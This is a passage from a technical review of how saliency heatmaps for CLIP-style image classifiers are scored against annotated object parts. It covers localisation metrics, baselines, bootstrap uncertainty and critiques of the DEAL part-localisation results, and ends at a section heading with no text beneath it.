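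The photographs can also make weak methods look good. *HiLRP* (2026) notes that ImageNet-S objects are large and centred, so any method whose heatmaps tend to peak near the middle gets a high pointing score. Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 methods on eight networks. Grad-CAM-type methods scored highest on most of the networks when the target was a box around the object, but stricter tests with pixel-level masks showed that most of this advantage came from the scoring scale saturating. A beak is small and often off-centre, so a ranking on whole objects is weak evidence about which method can find a beak.

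The rankings also changed with the type of network. *HiLRP* tested 14 earlier methods on ten networks, and each method failed on at least one network family. The best method for one model may therefore not be the best for another.

### Choices that change the result

Even with one method, the heatmap depends on several choices that papers often mention only briefly.

The text may name the class, the concept or both. In 60 photographs from MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, Zhao and colleagues compared the heatmap for a phrase with the heatmaps for its words. For matching pairs of an adjective and a noun, the phrase's heatmap was almost the same as the sum of the two word heatmaps (a cosine similarity of 0.975). Multiplying the word heatmaps, which would keep only the places that fit both words, gave a similarity of 0.787. When they asked for a "white horse" in a photograph with no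 white horse, the heatmap marked a horse.

If "red beak" behaves the same way, its heatmap on a cardinal covers the beak and everything red, which could explain the high numbers on the wing. Adding the class name would probably spread the heatmap further over the bird. The pattern may partly come from Grad-ECLIP itself, so it is worth checking with another method. Separate heatmaps for "red" and "beak" would also help show which word causes the high numbers on the wing.

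The tester also has to choose whether the heatmap explains the annotated class or the predicted one. Wang and colleagues used the annotated class, but a heatmap for that class can't show what led to a mistake. *DAVE* (2026), a newer heatmap method, explains the predicted class. The choice matters only when the prediction is wrong. Without further training, CLIP ViT-B/16 classified only 54.94% of CUB's birds correctly in Wang and colleagues' test, so the choice would change the heatmap for nearly half the images.

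When the heatmaps are for concepts, the choice of class also determines which list of concepts to use. If the model mistakes a cardinal for a zebra finch, the zebra finch's list may include an orange cheek, which has no correct region in a photograph of a cardinal.

The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of method. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM was worse at separating classes when applied to earlier layers. Zhao and colleagues summed Grad-ECLIP's heatmaps over several layers. They scored the results by how much adding the highlighted pixels helped CLIP match captions to images and how much removing them hurt. On image retrieval, the score fell from 0.033 for the last layer alone to 0.027 for the last two and −0.183 for the last eight. This supports using the last layer for Grad-ECLIP, though not necessarily for other methods or for multimodal language models.

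The model's patch size limits the heatmap's resolution. Li and colleagues compared heatmap methods on ViT-L/14, which has 256 patches, but tested bird parts on ViT-B/32, which has 49. A method that outlines whole objects well on the finer grid may not isolate a beak on the coarser one.

To compare a grid of patches with a mask, testers usually enlarge the grid by bilinear interpolation, which blends the values of neighbouring patches. The peak then falls on the centre of a patch. If patches are 32 pixels wide, a beak in the corner of the correct patch can be almost 23 pixels from the peak, so a test may record a miss even though that patch had the highest value. Interpolation also spreads value into neighbouring patches. If all the value is in one patch that isn't at the image's edge, only 56% of it (three quarters in each direction) stays inside that patch after enlargement. Copying each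 patch's value to all its pixels would keep 100% inside the patch but leave the heatmap blocky.

Normalisation can have an even larger effect. In a grid of 49 patches with a value of 5 on the beak and 4 everywhere else, the beak patch has 2.5% of the total. If the tester subtracts the lowest value from every patch, as many programs do before displaying a heatmap, the beak patch's share rises to 100%. The peak doesn't move, so pointing accuracy stays the same, but mass accuracy goes from almost nothing to perfect.

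The region selected from a heatmap is just as sensitive to the choice of cut-off. Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15% of the maximum, which in this example selects the whole image if applied before the subtraction. Li and colleagues kept values more than one standard deviation above the mean, which selects only the beak patch.

Gandelsman and colleagues subtracted a more informative baseline, the average heatmap over the descriptions of all ImageNet classes. This removes places that score high for any text. For "red beak", a tester could subtract the average heatmap over many other concepts to see where "red beak" scores higher than a typical concept.

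### Repeating the test with another method

A low localisation score for "red beak" may come from the model or from the extraction method. A practical control is to repeat the test with methods that work differently, such as Grad-CAM, Grad-ECLIP and the patch decomposition, while keeping the images, texts, enlargement and normalisation the same. The tester should report every score, not just the best. If only one method misses the beak, that method is the more likely cause. If all of them miss it but find the wing and tail, the problem is more likely to be in the model.

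The control takes little time for gradient-based methods. On the graphics card that Zhao and colleagues used, Grad-CAM, Chefer and colleagues' method and Grad-ECLIP together took about 0.05 seconds per image. At that rate, running all three with one text on each CUB photograph would take about ten minutes. RISE, which masks random parts of the image and records how the output changes, would take about 20 hours.

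Wang and colleagues ran a version of this control on ImageNet. They measured the share of correct predictions that met their threshold of having half the heatmap on the object. With Chefer and colleagues' method, the share was 89.39% for CLIP without further training and between 84.05% and 86.29% for three versions with further training. With the gradient of the attention weights alone, it fell to 74.79% for the original CLIP and to between 63.62% and 65.76% for the other three. The four models stayed in the same order, which supports the claim that further training made the evidence worse. But the claim that about nine in ten of the original CLIP's correct predictions rest on the object depends on the method. Both methods also use the same gradients, so their agreement on the order is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods would be.

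The ranking of models can change with the heatmap method. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) scored people's clicks on images against heatmaps from six models, first with RISE and then with HSIC, another method that alters the image. The peaks of the HSIC heatmaps nearly always fell in high-scoring regions of the RISE heatmaps. Yet the model ViT-S scored slightly above CLIP with RISE (0.803 against 0.797) and below it with HSIC (0.692 against 0.722). The paper describes the two rankings as highly correlated, at 0.714, but with only six models, a correlation that high could easily be due to chance (p = 0.111). Small differences between models are therefore worth interpreting only if they appear with more than one method.

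Methods that share a limitation can still agree on a misleading result. Grad-CAM, Grad-ECLIP and the patch decomposition all assign one number to each of CLIP's patches, so all three can fail on a part much smaller than a patch, even if the model relies on it.

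## Scoring a heatmap against a part

Testers mostly use five measures to compare a heatmap with an annotated part. These capture different kinds of agreement, so two of them can rank the same pair of heatmaps in opposite orders. For example, one heatmap for "red beak" might peak on the beak but have most of its value elsewhere, while another outlines the beak well but peaks just outside it.

In the formulas below, $h_i$ is the heatmap's value at cell i (a patch or a pixel), M is the set of cells on the part, |M| is the number of those cells, and N is the number of cells in the image.

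### The five measures

Pointing accuracy began as the "pointing game" of Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. They drew a heatmap for an object category that they knew was in the photograph, and counted a hit if its highest value fell on an object of that category:

$$\text{pointing accuracy}=\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}},\qquad \text{hit if } i^*=\arg\max_i h_i \in M$$

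The heatmap doesn't have to cover the whole object, and the classifier doesn't have to predict the right category.

Many tests also accept a near miss. With a tolerance r, the peak counts as a hit if

$$\min_{j\in M}\ \mathrm{dist}(i^*,j)\le r$$

Zhang and colleagues used a margin of 15 pixels because some of their heatmaps had only 7 cells along the image's shorter side. When that side was 224 pixels, each cell was 32 pixels wide, so the margin was about half a cell. The margin hardly matters for a large object such as a bus, but it enlarges the target around a beak 10 pixels square from 100 pixels to as many as 1,600. A test that uses a keypoint needs some tolerance, because otherwise the target is a single pixel. Ramachandram counts a hit if the peak is within one patch of the keypoint.

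Mass accuracy is the share of the heatmap's total value that lies on the part:

$$\text{mass accuracy}=\frac{\sum_{i\in M}h_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_i}$$

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) proposed this ratio as "relevance mass accuracy" in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. They tested it on computer-generated scenes, with questions such as what material the only small cyan sphere is made of, so they knew which object the answer depended on. The survey *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) calls the same ratio the "energy-based pointing game" when the target is a box, so a reader who sees "pointing game" in a results table should check which measure it means.

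The formula only works if no value is negative. If a heatmap's values sum to 3 on the beak and −1 everywhere else, its mass accuracy is 3/2, or 150%. Some methods, such as the patch decomposition, produce negative values, which the tester has to set to zero first.

IoU compares two regions, so the tester first picks a threshold τ and keeps the cells that reach it:

$$S_\tau=\{i:h_i\ge\tau\},\qquad \mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|S_\tau\cap M|}{|S_\tau\cup M|}$$

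Average precision (AP) uses only the order of the values. Sort the cells from highest to lowest. Precision $P_k$ is the share of the top k cells that lie on the part, and recall $R_k$ is the share of the part's cells that are among the top k. Then, with $R_0=0$,

$$\mathrm{AP}=\sum_{k=1}^{N}(R_k-R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

Average precision (AP) is the mean of the precision values at the ranks of the part's cells, since recall rises only at those ranks. AP is 1 if all of the part's cells rank above every other cell.

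The fifth measure is the distance from the heatmap's centroid, its centre of mass, to the part's keypoint. If $x_i$ is the position of cell i and κ the position of the keypoint,

$$c=\frac{\sum_i h_i x_i}{\sum_i h_i},\qquad D=\lVert c-\kappa\rVert$$

A lower distance is better. The centroid can be misleading when a heatmap has two peaks, such as one on each wing, because it falls between them, where the heatmap may be zero.

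### Two heatmaps, five measures

Two invented heatmaps show how far the measures can disagree. The image has 100 cells, and the beak covers 4 of them.

| Cells | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Beak | 4 × 0.05 = 0.20 | 4 × 0.05 = 0.20 |
| Next to the beak | 16 × 0.04 = 0.64 | 1 × 0.06 = 0.06 |
| All others | 80 × 0.002 = 0.16 | 95 × 0.0078 = 0.74 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the *pointing* test, map A scores a hit because its highest value, 0.05, occurs only on the beak. Map B misses because its highest value, 0.06, is next to the beak. With a tolerance of one cell, B also scores a hit.

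*Mass.* Both maps have 0.20 of their total of 1.00 on the beak, so both score 0.20.

To compute IoU, we threshold each map at half its maximum. For A the threshold is 0.025, which keeps the 4 beak cells and all 16 neighbours. The overlap with the beak is 4 cells and the union is 20, so the IoU is 4/20 = 0.20. For B the threshold is 0.03, which keeps the 4 beak cells and one neighbour, so the IoU is 4/5 = 0.80.

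In A, the beak cells rank first to fourth. Precision is 1 at each, so the average precision (AP) is 1.00. In B, the neighbour ranks first and the beak cells rank second to fifth, with precisions of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, so AP is 0.68.

*Centroid distance.* This measure also depends on the layout of the cells. Suppose they form a 10 by 10 grid, the beak is a 2 by 2 block centred 3 cells to the right of the image's centre, and A's neighbours surround the beak evenly. A is then the sum of an even background of 0.002 per cell, which totals 0.2 and has its centroid at the image's centre, and a further 0.8 centred on the beak. The combined centroid is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 cells from the beak's centre. In B, the even background totals 0.78, so the centroid is about 2.3 cells from the beak's centre.

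| Measure | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing | Hit | Miss |
| Pointing, one-cell tolerance | Hit | Hit |
| Mass accuracy | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| IoU at half the maximum | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| AP | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Centroid distance | 0.6 cells | About 2.3 cells |

A does better on pointing and AP because its beak cells have the highest values, though only by a small margin. Raising the 16 neighbours from 0.04 to 0.049 would leave both scores unchanged. B scores higher on IoU because those neighbours pass the threshold in A, while only one cell outside the beak does in B. Mass accuracy doesn't depend on where the other 0.80 of the mass lies, so it can't distinguish A, where that mass is mostly around the beak, from B, where it is spread over the whole image.

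B's lead in IoU depends entirely on the threshold:

| Threshold, as a share of the maximum | IoU of map A | IoU of map B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At a 10% threshold, B's haze passes, so the selected region is the whole image. At 90%, only the beak passes in A and only the false neighbour in B. Choe, Oh and colleagues (*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, 2020) object to fixed thresholds for this reason. They studied methods that learn to locate objects from class labels alone. Some newer methods spread their values over more of the object than an older one, which looked like progress at a fixed threshold. When each method got its own best threshold, most of the apparent improvement disappeared. They recommend AP when masks are available.

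AP also depends on how ties are handled. *VIGOR* computes precision after every cell, as in the example above. Choe and colleagues compute it at each threshold, so cells with the same value are selected together. Map B's four beak cells are tied, so they are selected at once. At that point 4 of the 5 selected cells are correct, and AP is 0.80 instead of 0.68. Ties are common when a tester enlarges a heatmap by copying each patch's value to all its pixels. They also affect pointing, because most programs return the first of several equal maxima, which would be the top-left pixel of the patch.

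### IoU or mass accuracy?

Wang and colleagues use a photograph from CUB to argue for mass accuracy. Two models classify the bird correctly, but one model's heatmap covers the bird's whole body and the other's covers mainly its head. The target is the outline of the whole bird.

| Heatmap | IoU | Mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole body | 65.5% | 53.1% |
| Head | 36.2% | 56.8% |

The head map scores far worse on IoU. Wang and colleagues consider both maps valid, because the head distinguishes this bird and neither map has much heat on the background. They prefer mass accuracy because it gives the two maps similar scores.

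The objection to IoU is a good one when the target is a whole object. A heatmap that selects exactly the head cannot have an IoU above the head's share of the bird's area, so IoU penalises a model for needing only part of the bird. The objection is weaker when the target is a beak and the concept is "red beak", since the concept already names the part that should matter. Neither score measures whether the models used the head or the body, which insertion and deletion scores are meant to test.

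Mass accuracy is also sensitive to faint values, which add up over a large background, as they do in map B. Here, 53.1% and 56.8% of the value is on the bird, so 43% to 47% is on the background, although both maps look nearly blank there. Subtracting the lowest value from every cell would remove much of this background value.

A few extreme values can distort the score in the other direction. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) reports that plain gradient maps scored best for one network by this measure, because a few pixels with very high values dominated the sum. For a box of n pixels, the paper instead counts how many of the n highest-scoring pixels lie inside it. Arras, Osman and Samek do the same calculation with a mask and call it "rank accuracy". Rank accuracy is 4/4 for map A and 3/4 for map B.

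The most serious weakness of mass accuracy is that heatmaps can score well by chance when the region is large. A heatmap with the same value everywhere has a mass accuracy of |M|/N, the region's share of the image. If a bird fills half the photograph, this heatmap scores 0.5, which is the threshold Wang and colleagues use to count evidence as valid. Boxes make the problem worse because they include background. For ImageNet and a dataset of dog breeds, Wang and colleagues used the box around the animal as the target, so the floor between a dog's legs counts as part of the dog.

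One way to reduce the problem is to leave out large targets. *Restricting the Flow* only used boxes that covered less than a third of the image, which left 11,849 of ImageNet's 50,000 or so validation photographs. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) keeps all sizes and divides the average value outside the region by the average value inside:

$$\mu=\frac{\frac{1}{N-|M|}\sum_{i\notin M}h_i}{\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}h_i}$$

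An even heatmap gives μ = 1 whatever the size of the region. For maps A and B, the average is 0.80/96 = 0.0083 outside the beak and 0.05 inside, so μ is 1/6. A mass accuracy of 0.20 on this small beak is therefore much better evidence of localisation than 0.50 on a bird that fills half the image, where μ is 1.

### Baselines

The size and position of the target also affect every other measure, so a score needs to be compared with the scores of heatmaps that contain no information about the part. Four baselines are useful.

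The simplest baseline is a uniformly random heatmap. If every cell is equally likely to be the peak, pointing accuracy equals the part's share of the image, and AP and mass accuracy are about the same. *VIGOR* scored random heatmaps at 5.7% for pointing and 5.8% for AP. The pointing baseline was 1.8% for textures, materials and shapes, but 17.3% for actions and spatial relations, which have much larger masks. A pointing accuracy of 20% would therefore be about eleven times chance for a texture such as "striped", but hardly better than chance for an action such as "sitting". Nishankar and colleagues used ImageNet-S photographs whose masks cover 18% of the image on average, so the lowest mass accuracy they report for plain gradients, 0.28, is only about one and a half times chance.

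A tolerance raises the baseline, and the effect depends on the grid. On Ramachandram's 32 by 32 grid, a keypoint away from the edge has 9 patches within one patch of it (its own and the 8 around it), so the chance of a hit is

$$\frac{9}{32\times 32}=\frac{9}{1024}\approx 0.9\%$$

On the 7 by 7 grid of CLIP ViT-B/32, the same rule gives 9/49, or about 18%. Two papers that both allow "one patch" can have baselines that differ by a factor of 20.

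Ramachandram describes a pointing accuracy of 8.0% as near chance, though it is about nine times the uniform baseline. The description may still be fair, because the uniform baseline is easy to beat. Most of its guesses land in the corners of the photograph, where birds rarely are.

The image-centre baseline allows for this by always pointing at the middle. *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* (2020) attributes much of the baseline's strength to photographers, who tend to put their subject near the centre. In the original pointing game, the baseline scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC, where the targets were boxes. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored slightly lower with one of the networks, at 68.1%. The baseline scored 27.7% on COCO, where the photographs are more crowded and the targets were masks. Zhang and colleagues also reported results on a harder subset, in which the target category covered less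 than a quarter of the image and another category was present. The baseline scored 42.6% on the PASCAL VOC subset and 19.4% on the COCO subset.

Guessing the centre of the image also finds many of the birds in CUB. Choe and colleagues turned a blob at the image's centre into a box, and it matched the box around the bird (with an IoU of at least 0.5) in 59.7% of the photographs. When they trained localisation methods with randomly chosen settings, about two thirds of the runs did worse than the blob. A model that only matches the blob's score may have learned nothing about where the bird is.

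For parts, a better guess is where the part usually lies. The average position of part p over the training images in which it is visible is

$$\mu_p=\frac{\sum_i v_{i,p}\,\kappa_{i,p}}{\sum_i v_{i,p}}$$

where $\kappa_{i,p}$ is the part's keypoint in image i and $v_{i,p}$ is 1 if the part is visible and 0 if not. Ramachandram uses these averages as starting points for the model's attention, which makes them an especially relevant baseline there, since the model could score some hits from memory. The positions must come from training images, because averages over the test images would give the baseline an unfair advantage.

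This baseline can be too weak for beaks. If half the birds face left and half face right, the average beak position is in the middle of the body, where there is hardly ever a beak. A safer baseline is the position that would have scored the most hits on the training images, which would be on one side or the other.

The whole-object baseline spreads the heatmap evenly over the bird's outline, as if the model had located the bird but could not distinguish its parts. Its mass accuracy is therefore the part's area divided by the bird's. If the bird in the 100-cell example covers 40 cells, this baseline is 4/40 = 0.10, compared with 0.04 for the uniform baseline over the whole image. Maps A and B score 0.20, which is five times the uniform baseline but only twice the whole-object baseline. The whole-object baseline is more important for claims about parts.

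Scoring each heatmap against the bird's outline also helps. Arras, Osman and Samek similarly measured how much value fell on any object in the scene, which they call a weak sanity check. If a heatmap has 20% of its value on the beak and 95% on the whole bird, the model has probably confused the parts. If only 30% is on the bird, the background is the bigger concern.

Some measures try to correct for bias towards the centre of the image, but *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* notes that one of them can favour methods biased towards the edges. Reporting the baselines next to an uncorrected score is simpler and leaves less room for error.

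### Small parts

Small parts have low baselines, but they can also have low ceilings. An eye that fills 14% of one patch, for example, limits mass accuracy to about 0.14, and IoU as well when the tester copies each value to all the pixels of its patch. A score of 0.07 looks like a failure but is half the maximum. Testers can find the ceiling by giving the patches that overlap the mask the best possible values and scoring the result like any other heatmap. A rescaled score then allows a fairer comparison between an eye and a wing:

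$$\text{rescaled score}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{baseline}}$$

The rescaled score is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the ceiling. When the ceiling is close to the baseline, rescaling turns small errors in the original score into large ones, so it is better to leave the part out.

Centroid distance avoids the ceiling because a centroid can fall between patch centres, but it can hide differences in where the heatmap peaks. Two versions of Ramachandram's model had nearly the same average centroid distance (1.07 and 1.04 patches) but pointing accuracies of 36.4% and 52.2%. Training had pulled both models' centroids towards the keypoints, so the distance mostly measures how well that training worked, and pointing accuracy is the more independent check.

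### Averaging

Suppose a test has 900 heatmaps for wings, of which 80% are hits, and 100 for beaks, of which 20% are hits. Pointing accuracy is 74% when averaged over all heatmaps. It is 50% when averaged within each part first and then across the two parts, which gives wings and beaks equal weight. A paper that reports only the 74% can hide the failure on beaks, because most of the heatmaps are for wings.

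Zhang and colleagues averaged within each category first. *VIGOR* averages over all image-concept pairs, and about three quarters of its masks are for objects and their parts, so these largely determine the overall score. A plain average over CUB's attributes would give the tail, which has 40 attributes, almost three times the weight of the eye, which has 14.

A third option is to compute precision and recall over the pixels of all images together, as Choe and colleagues do. A bird photographed from close up then counts for more than a distant one. Pooling also compares heatmap values across images, so they first rescale each heatmap to run from 0 to 1. For small parts, averaging by part is usually best, with each part's score reported alongside the average.

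### Uncertainty

A test on a few hundred photographs can produce differences by chance. In the video study *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) checked whether the frame with the highest value fell within the annotated step of a task, such as opening a bottle. Their random control scored 50.3%, 44.3% and 52.0% in comparisons for three models. Because the control ignores the model, these differences of up to 7.7 percentage points are almost certainly noise.

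The random control's mass accuracy was between 50.0% and 50.1% every time. Mass accuracy usually varies less from sample to sample than pointing does, because it averages over the whole heatmap, while each pointing result is only a yes or a no. The two measures also ranked two older heatmap methods differently for the largest model. Integrated gradients scored higher on pointing (48.7% against 47.0%), but MambaLRP scored higher on mass accuracy (55.7% against 50.0%). Given how much the random control's pointing score varied, integrated gradients' lead on pointing is probably due to chance.

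A bootstrap puts a number on this uncertainty:

1. Draw as many images as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Recompute the score on this sample, including every heatmap that belongs to each drawn image.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the scores.

The tester should sample whole images rather than single heatmaps, because heatmaps from the same photograph tend to succeed or fail together. For example, a blurred bird can spoil all of them. If each image has k heatmaps and the correlation between their results is ρ, the variance of the measured accuracy is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent heatmaps. CUB-Part has 299 images with 10 parts each. At a pointing accuracy of 50%, treating the 2,990 results as independent gives a margin of error of 1.8 percentage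 points. With ρ = 0.3, the variance is 3.7 times as large and the margin is 3.4 points.

To compare two heatmap methods, the tester should score both on the same resampled images and look at the range of the difference. Suppose method X scores 160 hits on 299 images and method Y scores 145. Both succeed on 140 images, X alone on 20 and Y alone on 5, so X leads by 5.0 percentage points. Treating the results as two separate samples gives a range of about −3 to 13 points, which includes zero. Comparing the methods image by image gives a range of about 1.8 to 8.2 points, because the images on which they agree no longer add noise.

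These intervals only account for the choice of photographs. If the claim is about birds in general rather than CUB's 200 species, the tester should resample species as well. A bootstrap over images also can't measure how much the heatmaps could change with a new training run, or how differently a second annotator could draw the border of the beak.

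## Results for CLIP and similar classifiers

CLIP's heatmaps for parts such as beaks overlap only slightly with the parts themselves. In 2024, Li and colleagues measured this overlap and proposed a training method, DEAL, to increase it without part annotations. The models in the paper are now old, but the doubts about its scoring method also apply to later work.

### How DEAL trains a model

DEAL starts from CLIP's existing weights and continues training on image-text pairs. GPT-3.5 supplies the concepts for each category, and the training text lists them, as in "An image of a northern cardinal with a red beak, a crest and a long tail". Training also minimises two extra terms. If $H_k$ is the heatmap for concept k, $H_{class}$ the heatmap for the class name and K the number of concepts, they are

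$$R_{disen}=-\sum_{k}\sum_{j\neq k}\mathrm{Dist}(H_k,H_j),\qquad R_{local}=\mathrm{Dist}\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k H_k,\;H_{class}\Big)$$

where Dist can be the sum of absolute differences. The first term falls as the concept heatmaps move apart. The second falls as their average approaches the class heatmap. If the heatmap for "northern cardinal" covers the whole bird, the concepts are supposed to divide the bird among themselves.

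Neither term specifies which concept belongs where. Swapping the heatmaps for "red beak" and "long tail" would not change the value of either term. The right assignment has to come from what CLIP had already learned or from matching the texts to the images. The terms can also make the heatmaps worse. If the class heatmap lies on a bird feeder, the second term pulls the concept heatmaps towards the feeder. The first term separates the heatmaps for "red beak" and "cone-shaped beak", although both belong in the same place. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by asking GPT-3.5 for features with minimal overlap.

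They then compared heatmaps for part names with the masks in CUB-Part and PartImageNet. The scores are mean IoU (mIoU) in percent:

| Image encoder | Dataset | CLIP | Ordinary fine-tuning | DEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | CUB-Part | 10.49 | 10.24 | 15.69 |
| ViT-B/32 | PartImageNet | 8.79 | 7.25 | 12.73 |
| ResNet-50 | CUB-Part | 6.31 | 6.52 | 12.04 |
| ResNet-50 | PartImageNet | 4.92 | 5.19 | 10.04 |

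Ordinary fine-tuning used the same concept texts, so the gain probably comes from the two extra terms. However, the starting level was very low. If a heatmap selected a region the same size as the part, an IoU of 15.69% would mean 27% of the region lay on the part, compared with 19% for the original CLIP.

### What DEAL's scores measure

The paper's headline results are two other scores, "localizability" and "disentanglability", which rose by 10.9% and 8.8% relative to the second-best model.

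Localizability is an insertion score. The tester starts from a blurred image, restores the pixels in order of their heatmap values, highest first, and records how quickly the concept's score rises. Despite its name, the metric doesn't use the location of any part, so if a model recognises "red beak" from the wing, a heatmap on the wing gets a good score.

Disentanglability is the first training term, computed on test images. A model trained to increase the distance between heatmaps will naturally do well on it, and Li and colleagues' own ablation on ImageNet shows how little a high value can mean:

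| ViT-B/32 model | Disentanglability | Localizability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.361 | 0.633 | 63.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.323 | 0.618 | 68.9% |
| Only the first term added | 0.702 | 0.623 | 62.7% |
| Only the second term added | 0.354 | 0.657 | 60.4% |
| DEAL (both terms) | 0.397 | 0.673 | 70.8% |

With only the first term, the heatmaps overlapped less but were no better placed. Disentanglability nearly doubled, while localizability fell slightly below that of the original CLIP.

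For all of DEAL's heatmap scores, including the part test, Li and colleagues scored each model with the same method they had used to train it, which was Chefer and colleagues' method for ViT-B/32 and Grad-CAM for ResNet-50. Training could therefore have raised the scores by changing the gradients and attention weights these methods use, with little change in what the model relies on. The similar gains on the two encoders don't rule this out, because neither was scored with a method it hadn't been trained with. Scoring the DEAL models with Grad-ECLIP or the patch decomposition would be a better check.

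Most of these objections do not invalidate the part test, because training used no part masks and the model could not have learned the right assignment of heatmaps to parts from the two loss terms alone. DEAL's heatmaps do fall closer to the parts when drawn by the method used in training. It is still unknown whether the model's use of the image also changed.

### Training with generated rationales

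Later in 2024, the same three researchers, Li, Ma and Peng, published a successor, *Beyond Accuracy*. They had GPT-4 write a small tree for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, with parts such as "beak" below the category and properties such as "yellow" below the part. The trees contain over 4,000 different rationales.

Four people, mostly graduate students, rated samples of 50 categories for factual consistency, comprehensiveness and visual separability. Their average ratings were between 4.5 and 4.9 out of 5. Two GPT-4 models then rated the full set and gave 964 categories at least 4. Models from the same family wrote and graded the texts, which is a weakness, though the models' ratings correlated with the human ones (0.82).

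The new training objective separates vectors instead of heatmaps. For each rationale r, it adds up the contributions $e_i$ of the patches whose heatmap values exceed a threshold τ:

$$h_r=\sum_i e_i\,\mathbf{1}[H_i^r>\tau]$$

The contributions come from the weighted patch decomposition. Training then aims for

$$D(h_r,h_{r'})\ge\epsilon\quad\text{and}\quad D\Big(\sum_r h_r,\;t_y\Big)\le\delta$$

where D is a distance and $t_y$ is the text vector of the category. In other words, different rationales should select different evidence, and all the evidence together should match "northern cardinal". As in DEAL, two rationales could exchange their regions without affecting either condition.

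Li, Ma and Peng trained CLIP ViT-B/32 in this way on ImageNet and tested it on CUB-Part. The scores are again mIoU in percent:

| Part | CLIP | Ordinary fine-tuning | Rationale training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso | 28.0 | 25.5 | 35.2 |
| Wings | 25.5 | 22.9 | 32.6 |
| Head | 16.6 | 13.5 | 25.3 |
| Tail | 9.9 | 5.8 | 12.7 |
| Eyes | 3.3 | 2.1 | 15.7 |
| Beak | 3.1 | 3.3 | 10.1 |
| Average | 14.4 | 12.1 | 21.9 |

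On PartImageNet, with its parts merged into 13 types, the average rose from 5.2 to 11.2. The CUB-Part result is easier to interpret because PartImageNet's photographs come from ImageNet, which was used in training.

Both conditions were necessary to improve on the original CLIP, which averaged 14.4 on CUB-Part. The average was 11.5 without the condition that separates rationales and 8.6 without the one that matches the category.

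The original CLIP scores 14.4 here and 10.49 in the DEAL paper, but on PartImageNet it scores lower here (5.2) than in the DEAL paper (8.79). The two papers group the parts differently, and the successor has its own heatmap method, so the difference between DEAL's 15.69 and the successor's 21.9 doesn't measure progress. The successor also uses the same kind of heatmap for both training and scoring its model, so it has the same weakness as DEAL.

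### Parts or whole birds?

Neither paper's part table includes a whole-object baseline, but a simple bound can replace it. Suppose a heatmap selects the same region S whatever part the text names, and the masks $M_p$ don't overlap. The union of S with any mask is at least as large as S, so

$$\sum_p\frac{|S\cap M_p|}{|S\cup M_p|}\;\le\;\sum_p\frac{|S\cap M_p|}{|S|}\;\le\;1$$

The IoUs of all the parts therefore add up to at most 100%. With CUB-Part's ten parts, such a heatmap can have an average IoU of at most 10%, or 12.5% if only eight parts are visible in the photograph. With six merged parts, the limit is about 16.7%.

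CLIP's averages of 10.49 and 14.4 are about what a heatmap that ignores the name of the part could achieve. Its scores also rise with the size of the part, from the beak to the torso, as they would if it highlighted most of the bird every time. In the example images in both papers, CLIP usually does mark the entire object. DEAL and the successor score higher than a heatmap that ignores the part's name could, so their heatmaps must distinguish some of the parts.

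DEAL's result on PartImageNet is less favourable. Objects in this dataset have at most five parts, so if the part masks together cover the whole object, a heatmap that covered exactly the whole object would average at least 20% across the parts. DEAL scores 12.73%. Its gain on this dataset could come from heatmaps that fit the object better but don't separate its parts.

The eye score of 15.7 is also surprisingly high. A ViT-B/32 patch covers about 71 by 71 pixels of a 500-pixel photograph. If the heatmap selects at least one patch's area, an IoU of 15.7% requires an eye at least about 32 pixels across. Some close-ups have eyes that large, but an average this high needs checking before anyone relies on it.

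### Part recognition without a heatmap

Testing only a model's answers avoids the doubts about heatmap methods. In *Real Classification by Description*, Baron, Tankel and colleagues (2024) gave CLIP bird photographs, each with six descriptions that differed in one attribute, such as "a bird with red wings" and "a bird with green wings". CLIP chose the right description 33% of the time, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. A model that could identify the right description for one photograph in five and chose at random for the rest would get the same score.

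| Attribute | CLIP | GPT-4 with vision |
|---|---|---|
| Neck size | 59% | 80% |
| Wing colour | 38% | 74% |
| Bill shape | 31% | 81% |
| Beak shape | 15% | 76% |
| Wing shape | 10% | 69% |
| Head shape | 2% | 92% |

CLIP's 2% on head shape is so far below chance that it must have consistently ranked one of the wrong descriptions above the right one. That description's text vector may be close to those of bird photographs in general. A tester could check this by subtracting each description's average similarity over many birds from its similarity to each photograph. CLIP also scored twice as high on "bill" as on "beak", though the words name the same part. The two rows may involve different species, but GPT-4's scores were similar on both, so the wording may partly explain the difference.

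The answer key is also imperfect. GPT-4 wrote and checked the correct descriptions for each species from text alone, so some of them won't fit a female or a young bird. These mismatches may explain some of GPT-4's errors with images, but they can't explain why CLIP did so much worse on the same questions.

Baron and colleagues also measured how much CLIP depends on class names. With species names alone, ViT-B/32 classified 51.5% of CUB's birds correctly. Adding descriptions in the style of Menon and Vondrick did not change this accuracy, and removing the names from those descriptions reduced it to 3.7%. Longer descriptions without names reached 15.1%. Given a text such as "northern cardinal, which has a red beak", CLIP seems to identify the species almost entirely from the name.

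Li, Ma and Peng replaced the concepts in ImageNet descriptions with random strings. CLIP's accuracy hardly changed (63.1% with concepts, 63.3% with random strings), while the accuracy of their rationale-trained model fell from 70.5% to 68.3%. The trained model was making some use of what the concepts meant, though the effect was small.

### Missing information or poor matching?

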